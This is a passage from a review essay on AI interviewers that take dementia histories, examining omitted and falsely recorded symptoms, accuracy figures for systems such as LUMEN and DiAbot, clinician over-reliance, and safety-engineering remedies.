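Neither Asgari et al. nor Taylor et al. give a separate rate for this error, but Asgari et al. found that 56 of the 191 invented sentences were false negatives of another kind, which contradicted something in the consultation. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), which tested a scribe on simulated medication histories, reports a similar reversal. The scribe got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong, but in one of them it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

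In the Emory data, the agent's 25 transcripts contained 371 denials and 192 symptoms that nobody discussed. If summaries recorded both as "no", about a third of the 563 negative findings would be for symptoms that were never discussed. For the specialists' interviews, which left 478 symptoms undiscussed, the share would be 78%.

An accuracy score may not reveal the error, and can even improve because of it. Most symptoms that nobody raises are absent, so a program that writes "no" for all of them will usually be right. In the earlier invented scoring example, 30 of the 150 absent symptoms were ambiguous or undiscussed. Recording all 30 as denied would raise specificity from 78% to 98% and leave sensitivity unchanged at 80%. This would harm the few patients who do have the symptom, because their clinician would then have a reason not to ask about it.

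A summary form with only "yes" and "no" boxes almost guarantees this error, so it needs a third option. Asgari and colleagues told the model to write "not mentioned" where the transcript was silent, and the prompt that also allowed a problem's status to be "unknown" was among their best. They changed other instructions at the same time, so they can't say how much this one helped. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors, has a similar rule for its simulated patients, who must not treat anything missing from the case notes as absent or normal.

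Automated checking may not catch errors that the instructions fail to prevent. As its title indicates, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) concerns automated judges that can confirm what a note contains but overlook what it lacks. Its grading instructions count it as a critical error if a note loses a negative finding that helps rule out serious disease. They also allow a note to leave out hesitations and filler. That is reasonable for most consultations, but in a dementia interview, a patient's long struggle to find the word "kettle" may be the most useful part of the answer.

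### What a safe summary would contain

The Emory agent currently produces a bare transcript, but Breithaupt and colleagues think a clinical version should produce a concise summary instead. They want it to include:

- each symptom, with examples and quotations
- a timeline of when problems began and how they changed
- clear markers for symptoms that were ambiguous or not discussed
- a note of any disagreement between patient and informant

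Each item helps prevent an error described above. A quotation lets the clinician see whether "hallucinations: present" means the patient saw a cat in the kitchen that wasn't there or misperceived a coat on a hook. The timeline records the order of events, though the model can still get that order wrong. Markers distinguish questions that were never asked from symptoms the patient denied.

For the man who mentioned a cat, the entry might read: "Hallucinations: patient denies. Later said a cat 'keeps slipping behind the sofa' and that they have no cat. Wife not asked." This is longer than "hallucinations: denied", but it gives a clinician what they need to decide what to ask next.

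Brevity is the requirement that causes the most difficulty. Breithaupt and colleagues want the summary to highlight the most relevant symptoms, but relevance depends on which diagnosis the reader has in mind. The man's kicking looks like a side issue to someone who already suspects Alzheimer's disease, but it may be the most important fact in the interview to someone considering Lewy body dementia. A model that shortens the history must judge which symptoms are relevant, even if nobody asks it for a diagnosis. A fixed section for the symptoms that distinguish the main types of dementia would help, because the model could not leave them out to save space.

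The team has not tested such a summary, but its 2026 presentation lists clinician-facing summaries as a next step, along with specialists' judgement of the diagnosis. A useful first experiment would give some specialists the full transcript and others only the summary, then compare their diagnoses. If the summary group more often chose Alzheimer's disease for patients with Lewy body features, the team could check which sentences from the transcript the summaries had left out.

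### LUMEN's results

Unlike the Emory agent, LUMEN has already produced figures for diagnostic categories. The Newcastle team has tested two quite different versions.

| | 2025 prototype | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Mistral 7B, chosen from four | Qwen3-30B-A3B, chosen from seven |
| Test dialogues | 16, with clinicians playing carers | 54, half role-played by clinicians and half written by GPT-4 |
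| Source of the category | LUMEN's own diagnostic output | Fixed rules applied to LUMEN's summary |
| AUROC | 0.89 for dementia against normal cognition, 0.66 for subtypes | 0.95 averaged across categories |
| Weakest result | Lewy body dementia | Mild cognitive impairment (0.77) |
| Agreement with clinicians (kappa) | 0.82 | 0.88 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a program ranks cases. If a program scores dialogues by how strongly they suggest dementia, its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dialogue about a person with dementia scores higher than one about a person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The prototype's AUROC for distinguishing subtypes was 0.66, so it got about a third of such comparisons wrong.

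Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If six categories are equally common, two raters guessing at random will agree one time in six, so a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on about 90% of dialogues.

Tang and colleagues attribute the prototype's poor result on Lewy body dementia to "symptom-reporting inaccuracies". This is consistent with a lost symptom leading to a wrong diagnosis, but the phrase could mean either that the clinicians playing carers described the symptoms poorly or that the program recorded them poorly. There were also only sixteen dialogues, or about three for each subtype and for normal cognition. The kappa of 0.82 is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.66, unless the kappa mainly reflects agreement on the easier question of whether dementia was present.

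The 2026 version uses fixed rules, so the same summary always gives the same answer, and a clinician can trace which entry produced it. Harrison and colleagues report AUROCs of 1.00 for Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia. If the average of 0.95 weights all six categories equally, the remaining three, including Lewy body dementia, must average about 0.98. By these figures, the prototype's problem with Lewy body dementia has almost disappeared.

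That improvement may not hold with real carers. The 54 dialogues are retellings of six written cases, an average of nine per case. There was one case each for Alzheimer's disease, Lewy body dementia, vascular dementia, frontotemporal dementia, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. An AUROC of 1.00 for Alzheimer's disease therefore means that the system could distinguish retellings of one Alzheimer's case from retellings of the other five cases. This is a useful check that the software works, but it includes only one fictional patient with each condition.

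The test is also circular, as the team acknowledges. Clinicians wrote each case to represent a diagnosis, clinicians or GPT-4 acted it out, and the rules then looked for features that clinicians associate with that diagnosis. The test therefore covered only textbook presentations. A real daughter might notice her father's hallucinations but never think to mention them, or might describe his fluctuating alertness as "good days and bad days". None of the six cases represented patients who have both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease, which often occur together, or people with memory complaints who have depression or sleep apnoea.

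Kappa also does not measure what the interview failed to obtain. Two clinicians rated each dialogue, and the team compared their ratings with the category from the rules. If a dialogue never mentions dreams or hallucinations, the clinicians and the rules can agree on Alzheimer's disease and both be wrong about the patient. Their agreement tests only whether the summary and rules preserved what was in the dialogue. The reported confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.93 also looks too narrow. A simple calculation that treats the 54 dialogues as unrelated gives roughly 0.78 to 0.98, and the interval should probably be wider still because the dialogues retell the same six stories.

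Accuracy usually falls on new cases, even when the data are real. Omidi and colleagues reviewed a GPT-4 screening test for mild cognitive impairment whose AUROC fell from 0.91 on the data used to develop it to 0.80 on other people from the same collection. Harrison and colleagues rightly state that their results do not show real-world diagnostic performance.

The 0.77 for mild cognitive impairment is probably the most informative number, because it shows that the system has trouble even with tidy cases. This condition differs from normal ageing and dementia in the degree of change, which a list of present or absent symptoms captures poorly. "Sometimes forgets appointments" could describe a healthy 75-year-old, a person with mild impairment or someone with early dementia whose husband now keeps the diary.

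*Automatic Analysis Of Informant-based Collateral Information For Dementia Detection* describes a planned study that would remove one part of the loop by using the words of real informants. The study will interview 40 relatives and carers of people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, then compare a small language model's suggested diagnoses with those of a neurologist and an old age psychiatrist. The experts will judge the same transcripts as the model, so neither will have any information that the interviewees leave out. LUMEN's first study with real carers is under way.

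### A perfect rule with imperfect answers

*DiAbot* also divides the work between a language model and a fixed rule. It estimates how severe dementia is but does not identify the cause. GPT-4o interviews the user about the six areas of a standard scale, the Clinical Dementia Rating: memory, orientation, judgement, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. It scores each area from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). A decision tree then applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the memory score is above a certain level, to turn the six scores into an overall stage.

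The decision tree gave the right stage for 99.86% of the records held back to test it. The scale already has an official rule for calculating the stage from the six scores, so the tree only had to reproduce that rule. The scores also came from clinicians, with no chatbot involved. *DiAbot* makes both points and does not present the figure as diagnostic accuracy.

To test the language model, the system's developer wrote 80 scripted patient conversations and compared the model's scores for each with their own. All six scores matched in 76 conversations (95%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 98%). There was no second rater, and the developer knew the model's output while scoring. Nobody has yet measured the accuracy of the whole system, from a real patient's answers to the final stage.

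Disagreements were concentrated in home and hobbies, at the border between questionable and mild impairment. This is close to the distinction that was hardest for LUMEN. In both systems, the rules are reliable, but the step that converts an ordinary description of daily life into a grade is weak.

*DiAbot* also interviews only the patient, although the official scale calls for an informant as well. A woman with anosognosia may sincerely report that she manages everything at home. The model will score her answer as 0, and the tree will calculate a milder stage from it. Inspecting the tree's decision will not reveal the error, because every step after her answer was correct.

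### What a positive result means in different clinics

Earlier tests of chatbots as screening tools show why accuracy figures need careful reading. Omidi and colleagues re-examined a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard read transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. About half had Alzheimer's disease. Bard identified 89% of the people with Alzheimer's, and GPT-4 identified 56% of those without it. Both results sounded encouraging.

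But Bard also labelled 58% to 64% of the healthy people as having Alzheimer's, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 answered "unsure" for more than half of the people with the disease. Overall accuracy was 52% for ChatGPT-3.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 54% for Bard, while a program that labelled everyone healthy would have scored 51%. All three models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model could do, but quoting a current model's sensitivity without its specificity would be just as misleading.

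How likely a positive result is to be right depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. *DiAbot* cites an earlier language-model chatbot with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for early dementia. The table applies those figures to 1,000 people in each of two settings, a memory clinic where 60% have the condition and a general practice where 10% do.

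| | 60% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 510 | 85 |
| False positives | 48 | 108 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 91% | 44% |
| True negatives | 352 | 792 |
| False negatives | 90 | 15 |
| Share of negative results that are right | 80% | 98% |

The program is equally accurate in the general practice and the memory clinic, but most of its positive results in the general practice are wrong because far more of the people tested there are healthy. In the memory clinic, one negative result in five is wrong, so a negative result is not a good enough reason to cancel an appointment.

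A study of real primary care visits shows the same effect. Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that software trained to detect cognitive impairment from the sound of patients' voices had a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 63.6%. The article describes its accuracy as high, although only 30.4% of positive results were correct. These figures imply that about 19% of the patients were impaired. In a clinic where 60% were, about 74% of the same software's positive results would be correct.

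The calculation applies to each diagnostic category separately, so a memory clinic can't rely on its high overall rate of dementia to keep false labels rare. If one in ten of its patients has Lewy body dementia, and a program has 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for that disease, more than half of the program's Lewy body labels would be wrong. LUMEN's test used roughly equal numbers of dialogues for a common disease and for much rarer ones, so its results don't show how many such false labels a real clinic would see.

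Sensitivity and specificity can also change between clinics. Patients in general practice tend to have milder symptoms than those a GP has already referred, and milder cases are harder to detect. The 44% in the table may therefore be optimistic.

### Whether withholding a diagnosis prevents misclassification

The Emory team addresses these problems by having the agent give no diagnosis or recommendation, which the team argues rules out invented clinical conclusions.

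This is true in the narrow sense that the agent cannot write "Alzheimer's disease" on a record. Producing only a transcript also avoids the false positives in the table, because the agent gives no positive results. A clinician reading the transcript sees the patient's own words and can reach a different view than the model might have. These are good reasons to prefer a transcript to a label, at least until someone has tested the label on real patients.

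An AI interviewer can lead to a harmful misdiagnosis without stating a false conclusion, because its record influences the specialist's diagnosis. If the agent skips the question about dreams, and the specialist relies on the transcript and does not ask either, a man with Lewy body dementia may be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The specialist makes the error in this case, but the missing question causes it.

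The claim also leaves out speech recognition errors. A misheard phrase such as "he's out at night" puts a false statement about the patient into the transcript. The Emory staff corrected their transcripts, but a busy clinic may not.

A summary would weaken the argument further. "Gradual memory loss over four years, no hallucinations, walks normally" doesn't mention a disease, but most clinicians will read it as Alzheimer's. Breithaupt and colleagues also suggest that summaries could flag patients who need an expedited evaluation. To do this, the system must classify patients as urgent or non-urgent, which would produce its own false positives and false negatives. Flagging a patient as urgent also comes close to the recommendation that the current agent avoids giving.

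Withholding a diagnosis also makes an AI interviewer harder to test. The Newcastle team can compare LUMEN's category with the diagnosis a patient eventually receives. The Emory agent doesn't give a category, so testing whether its transcripts cause misclassification means following the clinicians who read them, which is slower and more expensive.

The agent might also prevent some misclassifications. When the Emory reviewers found clinically relevant information in an agent transcript that was missing from the specialist's interview, the reviewing neurologist contacted the treating clinician. The team has not reported how often this happened or whether it changed any diagnosis. That information would be better evidence of the agent's effect on diagnosis than the fact that it doesn't assign a diagnostic label.

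## Over-reliance: when the clinician trusts the record too far

A specialist who reads "hallucinations: denied" and does not ask again has relied on the AI interviewer. This saves a minute if the patient has no hallucinations, but if he has them and did not recognise them as hallucinations, probably nobody else in the clinic will ask, and the error will carry into the diagnosis. The usual response to this concern is that a clinician reviews the program's output. How much protection that gives depends on how clinicians respond to that output, and researchers have studied this much more with AI diagnoses than with histories taken by AI.

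### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance means trusting the AI interviewer's record more than its accuracy warrants. Doctors reasonably accept a laboratory's sodium result without repeating the test because the laboratory is rarely wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise argues that whether clinicians should give an AI recommendation more weight than their own assessment depends on the quality of the recommendation and their grounds for accepting it. On the Emory figures, a doctor could be justified in trusting a "yes" in the record but not a "no".

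One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow incorrect advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). A doctor makes the first kind of error by accepting a recorded fall that never happened, and the second by not asking about dreams because the summary doesn't mention them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention, so a tired doctor at the end of a long clinic can over-rely on a record without thinking highly of it.

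Anchoring is the tendency of a first impression to bias later judgements. A GP's letter that reads "probable Alzheimer's" can cause it, and so can an AI record, even an accurate one. If the record opens with two pages about forgetfulness, the doctor may then hear "he has good days and bad days" as ordinary variation when it describes the fluctuating alertness of Lewy body dementia.

Relying on AI interviewers may also weaken clinicians' own interviewing skills, but too slowly for a trial that lasts an afternoon to detect. A trainee who always starts from a finished history may never learn to take a difficult one, and an experienced nurse may get out of practice.

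Patients can also rely too much on the record. After 46 minutes with the program, a woman may assume the doctor already knows about the cat she keeps glimpsing, and so not bring it up. The doctor sees no mention of a cat in the record and assumes there is nothing to discuss. The Emory study could not reveal this problem, because families knew the agent's interview was only for research. In routine use, they would have less reason to repeat themselves to the doctor. None of the trials described below measured how often patients leave something out because they have already told the program.

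### The argument from clinician review

The case for clinician review as a safeguard rests on four claims:

1. The clinician reads the record.
2. Errors are visible in it.
3. The clinician has time to check.
4. The clinician would ask again about anything important.

In the largest trial of AI-written pre-visit histories, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*) randomly assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China to use a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, to use it with a helper, or to go without. PreA talked with each user for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report containing a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, enough time to read about 60 words at a normal speed of about 240 words a minute.

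A memory specialist has longer appointments and would presumably read for longer, but there is also far more to read. Judging by the average number and length of turns, an Emory transcript is about 3,700 words long when the agent has all its scripts at once and 5,300 when it has one at a time. Reading it would take 15 to 22 minutes, while the specialists' history-taking took a median of only 25 minutes. Most clinicians would want a summary, and would then see only the transcript errors that the summary preserves.

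If the record includes a fall that never happened, the doctor can ask about it, and the patient or his wife will probably correct the error. When the record omits a fall, nothing in it prompts the doctor to ask. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, concludes that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Omissions also appear to be more common than inventions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists one evaluation with 25 omissions and 2 inventions in 100 summaries, and another with 6 omissions and 1 invention in 50 notes.

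Review catches many mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who reads an AI interviewer's record was not at the interview, so she cannot compare the record with her own memory, as she could when checking a scribe's note after a consultation.

PreA shortened consultations from an average of 4.4 minutes to 3.1, and participating doctors saw about 15% more patients per shift than matched colleagues who did not take part. The matched comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the hospitals gained appointments, with no sign that doctors spent the saved minutes checking the record. That was reasonable in an overcrowded hospital, and an English memory service with a waiting list of several months would be tempted to do the same.

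Time pressure may make over-reliance more harmful without making it more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they had correctly judged whether the percentage was above a cut-off but abandoned that judgement to follow a wrong AI estimate. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The experts corrected a mistake with the AI's help in only 29 assessments. These counts are small, and the researchers had to rely on descriptive statistics.

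Relying on doctors to ask again conflicts with the purpose of an AI interviewer. A doctor who repeated the whole history would catch many errors without opening the record, but the program would then save no time. Breithaupt and colleagues hope that clinicians will come to trust findings recorded as "absent", which is probably the only way a long interview can shorten an appointment. But as the program's reputation improves, clinicians will less often repeat the questions that would expose its errors.

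The Emory pilot shows the value of asking patients about symptoms again. When specialists did so, patients reported 25 of the symptoms they had denied to the agent. A specialist who had read and trusted those denials would not have asked. The specialists did not see the transcripts, so the study provides no evidence about how many would still have asked after reading them.

Clinician review is therefore fairly good at catching invented symptoms, provided someone reads the record. It catches an unasked question only if the record makes the gap obvious, and it rarely catches a false denial unless the doctor already has a reason to doubt the answer.

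### How often a recorded "no" is wrong

A doctor deciding whether to ask again needs to know how likely a recorded "no" is to be wrong. As with a diagnostic label, this depends partly on how common the symptom is. If *p* is the share of patients with the symptom, the chance that a "no" is wrong is

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

If 300 of 1,000 patients have a symptom, an agent with the Emory pilot's overall sensitivity of 83.5% records "yes" for about 250 of them and "no" for the other 50. With specificity of 100%, it also records "no" for all 700 patients without the symptom. About 50 of the 750 "no" entries, or 6.6%, are therefore wrong.

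At 40%, the pilot's lowest figure for a single symptom, the agent would record "no" for 180 of the 300, and about 20% of all its "no" entries would be wrong.

| Patients who have the symptom | False "no" at 83.5% sensitivity | False "no" at 40% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| 60% | 19.8% | 47.4% |

If 30% of patients have a symptom, a "no" from the more sensitive interview lowers the probability that a patient has it from 30% to 6.6%. A "no" from the less sensitive one lowers it only to about 20%, which hardly justifies the doctor skipping the question. Lower specificity would make little difference, since using the pilot's earlier figure of 90.8% only raises the 6.6% to 7.2%.

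The calculation assumes that the patient gave a clear answer. If a summary also records unasked questions as denials, the error rate will be higher.

Whether 6.6% is acceptable depends on the symptom. Omitting one more example of misplaced keys will harm nobody. But antipsychotics are dangerous in Lewy body dementia, so before prescribing one, a doctor would want to be much surer that the patient has no hallucinations. The Emory agent recorded about 15 denials per patient, so at 6.6% a typical record would contain one false "no", with nothing to distinguish it from the 14 true ones.

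To reduce the error to 1% for a symptom that 30% of patients have, the agent would need a sensitivity of about 97.6%. Showing that it had reached this level would take roughly 125 patients with the symptom and no misses, which means interviewing more than 400 people. The pilot had only 25 pairs of interviews, far too few to support the advice to "trust the absent findings" for any particular symptom.

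### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received.

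Doctors scored 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with recommendations that included errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors looked at the advice, although they did not have to.

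All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced over-reliance somewhat, but it did not eliminate it.

Experience offers better protection, though studies disagree about how much it helps. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool to judge skin conditions. When the tool was wrong but its explanation was fluent, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. Experienced primary care doctors' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did.

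*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experienced radiologists did much worse when shown wrong ratings attributed to AI. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had rated a set of mammograms, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

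That study did not use a language model, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high. Still, trust would grow in a similar way in a memory clinic, through an early run of correct answers. A doctor will probably check the first few records. If every "yes" is right, the doctor may conclude that the program is accurate and start to trust each "no" as well, even though checking the "yes" answers gave no information about the "no" answers.

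Specialists in a memory clinic may be fairly good at not being misled by bad records. But developers also hope to use AI interviewers in primary care, where fewer clinicians know what a dementia history should contain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

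### Benefit and under-use

Clinicians also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model and the rest only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model would have scored higher if they had relied on it more.

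Later results are more favourable. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors with a chatbot spent longer on each case and made safer decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that pointed out where its assessment differed from the doctor's. The 70 doctors in their study scored 82 to 85% with it, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

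An AI tool can also increase workload without much benefit. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that never received an answer, which gave staff more to review. An AI interviewer could have the same problem. If clinicians never open its records, patients will have spent up to an hour on an interview, and the additional symptoms it found won't inform their care.

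In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

The doctors improved by nearly 12 points on average, but that average does not show how often they misjudged the AI's advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 64.3% of the time, so they rejected about a third of the advice they should have taken. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they held firm 64.6% of the time, so they accepted about a third of the advice they should have rejected.

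The PreA trial was not a strong test of over-reliance, although its results look reassuring. Tao and colleagues checked whether a classifier could distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had received PreA reports from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than chance, and they regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's content. However, the doctors read each report on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to stop them copying text into their notes. About three in ten histories had no doctor's note to compare. The researchers also did not plant errors in the reports. If a doctor skips a question because a report contains a false "no", the resulting note will look like any other, so comparing notes would not reveal the error.

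### Whether these findings apply to a history

Most of these trials tested advice, and the Emory team's agent gives none. In their slides, Breithaupt and colleagues describe its role as "Informs, never directs care." Because the agent shows no diagnosis, a doctor cannot defer to a wrong one. This removes the most obvious route to automation bias and is a good reason to doubt that the Pakistani figures apply directly to a memory clinic.

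But a wrong history may be harder to resist than a wrong diagnosis. Every doctor in the trials had an accurate description of the case, so a knowledgeable one could notice if the recommended disease clashed with the blood results or the patient's age. A false "no" in the history makes the description itself wrong. A specialist can then reason correctly and still reach the wrong disease, and expertise does not help much because nothing in the record contradicts the conclusion.

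Unlike the trial doctors, a memory specialist has the patient in the room to question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks, with no live consultation. The specialist could catch errors that no reader of a written case could, but only by continuing to ask questions.

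The general finding that some clinicians accept incorrect output from a language model, even with training and experience, probably transfers to AI interviews. The protective effect of experience transfers less well, because an expert is better at noticing that a record omits sleep but no better at detecting a false denial. The effect sizes do not transfer, because researchers planted errors far more densely than they would occur in a clinic. Rare errors do less total harm, but people may also be less alert to them.

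Clinicians may also press developers to abandon the "informs, never directs" design. In the PreA trial, 72 of the 111 specialists considered the program useful for clinical decisions. Of these, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as a valuable feature and 56 named its history-taking. If memory specialists feel the same way, they may ask developers for diagnostic suggestions, which the Emory team deliberately left out. The evidence on wrong advice would then apply more directly.

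### Remedies in the record and the clinic

A separate list of undiscussed and unclear symptoms lets the doctor see gaps in the interview that the record would otherwise hide. Breithaupt and colleagues propose marking these symptoms in future summaries. The list must be short enough to use. The Emory agent left about 11 of 35 symptoms per patient undiscussed, unanswered or ambiguous, and a doctor who sees 11 warnings in every record will soon ignore them. Restricted to the 21 core symptoms, the list would have about five entries, if the reported medians are close to the averages. Such a list is easy to add and has few drawbacks, but it cannot help with false denials, because the agent asked about those symptoms and got an answer.

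Each finding in a summary should link to a quotation from the transcript, so that it is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* describes evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, though they can increase it in other cases. Doctors can read one sentence much faster than a transcript, so quotations should help them catch symptoms that the summary invented or attributed to the wrong person.

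They could also make a wrong finding more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were initially right kept their answer when shown a wrong one in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they judged that none of the wrong answer's sources supported it. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The researchers did not randomise how supportive the sources were, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes how systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

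If a patient who has hallucinations denies them, the record may read "Hallucinations: denied ('No, nothing like that')". The quotation is accurate, but the patient's answer was wrong. The linked excerpt should therefore include the question as well as the answer, and identify the speaker. A doctor can then see that the agent asked about four things at once, or that the patient's wife did not comment.

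**Forming a view before reading.** In Xu and colleagues' experiment, doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's opinion first. Everett and colleagues directly compared the two orders and found no significant difference in overall score, with a slight advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. These results are compatible because Everett's team planted no errors and their model was usually right, so deferring to it did doctors little harm and perhaps some good. Order matters most when the AI is wrong, and doctors won't know when that is.

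This remedy is harder to apply to a history than to a diagnosis. A doctor needs some facts to form a view, and if she takes a full history to get them, she no longer needs the record. As a compromise, she could ask the patient and relative an open question or two, such as what changed first, write down the leading possibilities, and only then open the record. This would take a few minutes and make the record less useful for planning the visit. Writing down a view from the referral letter alone would be quicker, but it risks anchoring her to the GP's view instead of the program's.

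The AI interviewer may need similar protection from the doctor's opinion. Everett and colleagues saw signs that their model leaned towards clinicians' answers, although they had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. An interviewer that receives a letter suggesting Alzheimer's might likewise focus on questions about memory and neglect to ask about sleep.

Reliance should fall if doctors know how often the record is wrong, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations among possible ways to reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested two warnings together on 72 doctors trained in AI. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light for each case, calculated from ratings by three other language models. Half the cases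 contained deliberate errors, and doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light would work poorly for a patient's history. Other models could compare a summary with its transcript, but they could not detect that a patient's "no" was false, so the light might well be green. The accuracy figure is more promising. A record could print "denied; this program misses about one case in six" beside a symptom, if someone had measured the miss rate for that symptom. However, we can't tell from the trial how well the accuracy figure would work without the traffic light.

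**Asking a few critical questions again** is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses false denials. The questions should concern symptoms that the program could plausibly miss and that would change what the doctor does. For most patients, a reasonable set would cover hallucinations, acting out dreams, fluctuating alertness, who handles the money and medicines, and thoughts of suicide. Five questions might take five minutes, leaving most of a 25-minute history for other matters.

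Asking again will not catch every false denial. If it catches half, the share of denials that are wrong falls from 6.6% to 3.4% for a symptom that 30% of patients have. A patient who is unaware of a symptom will deny it twice, so the doctor should change the wording or ask someone else. A patient who says no to "Do you have hallucinations?" may say yes to "Do you ever see an animal or a person out of the corner of your eye?", and a wife may answer differently when her husband is out of the room.

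The clinic would also have to reserve those five minutes for the repeated questions. If managers book more patients because the program has shortened the history, the questions are easy to drop, especially since the answers will usually be the same. They would be harder to skip if specialists had to record the answers in their own notes and could not copy them from the AI record.

The doctor can deal with the patient's assumption at the same time by saying, "I've read the summary, but it may have missed things. What did you tell the computer that you most want me to know?" Asking this takes less than a minute and lets the woman who saw the cat mention it again.

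## Testing before use: hazard analysis, simulated patients and safety cases

Safety engineers try to find errors before a program is used, whereas a clinician who repeats a question can catch an error only after the program has made it. The engineers work out on paper how a system could hurt somebody, design safeguards, and test whether they work. In a University of York doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) applied this approach to a telephone agent that follows up cataract patients in NHS hospitals.

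### From fault to harm

Engineers distinguish between faults, failures, hazards and harm. A fault is a defect or an adverse condition, such as speech recognition software trained on too few elderly voices. It can go unnoticed until it causes a failure, when the system does not do its job. For example, the software writes "he's out at night" when a patient's wife said "he shouts at night". The failure creates a hazard, a state of the system that could lead to patient harm. Here, the hazard is a record that lacks a sign of Lewy body dementia. Harm follows if a doctor relies on the record and prescribes an antipsychotic that the patient cannot tolerate.

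A safeguard can act at any link in this chain. Aftab calls it preventive if it stops a fault from causing a failure, and mitigating if it stops a failure from causing harm. Better speech recognition is preventive. Having a doctor ask the wife again is mitigating, and it can help no matter what caused the gap in the record.

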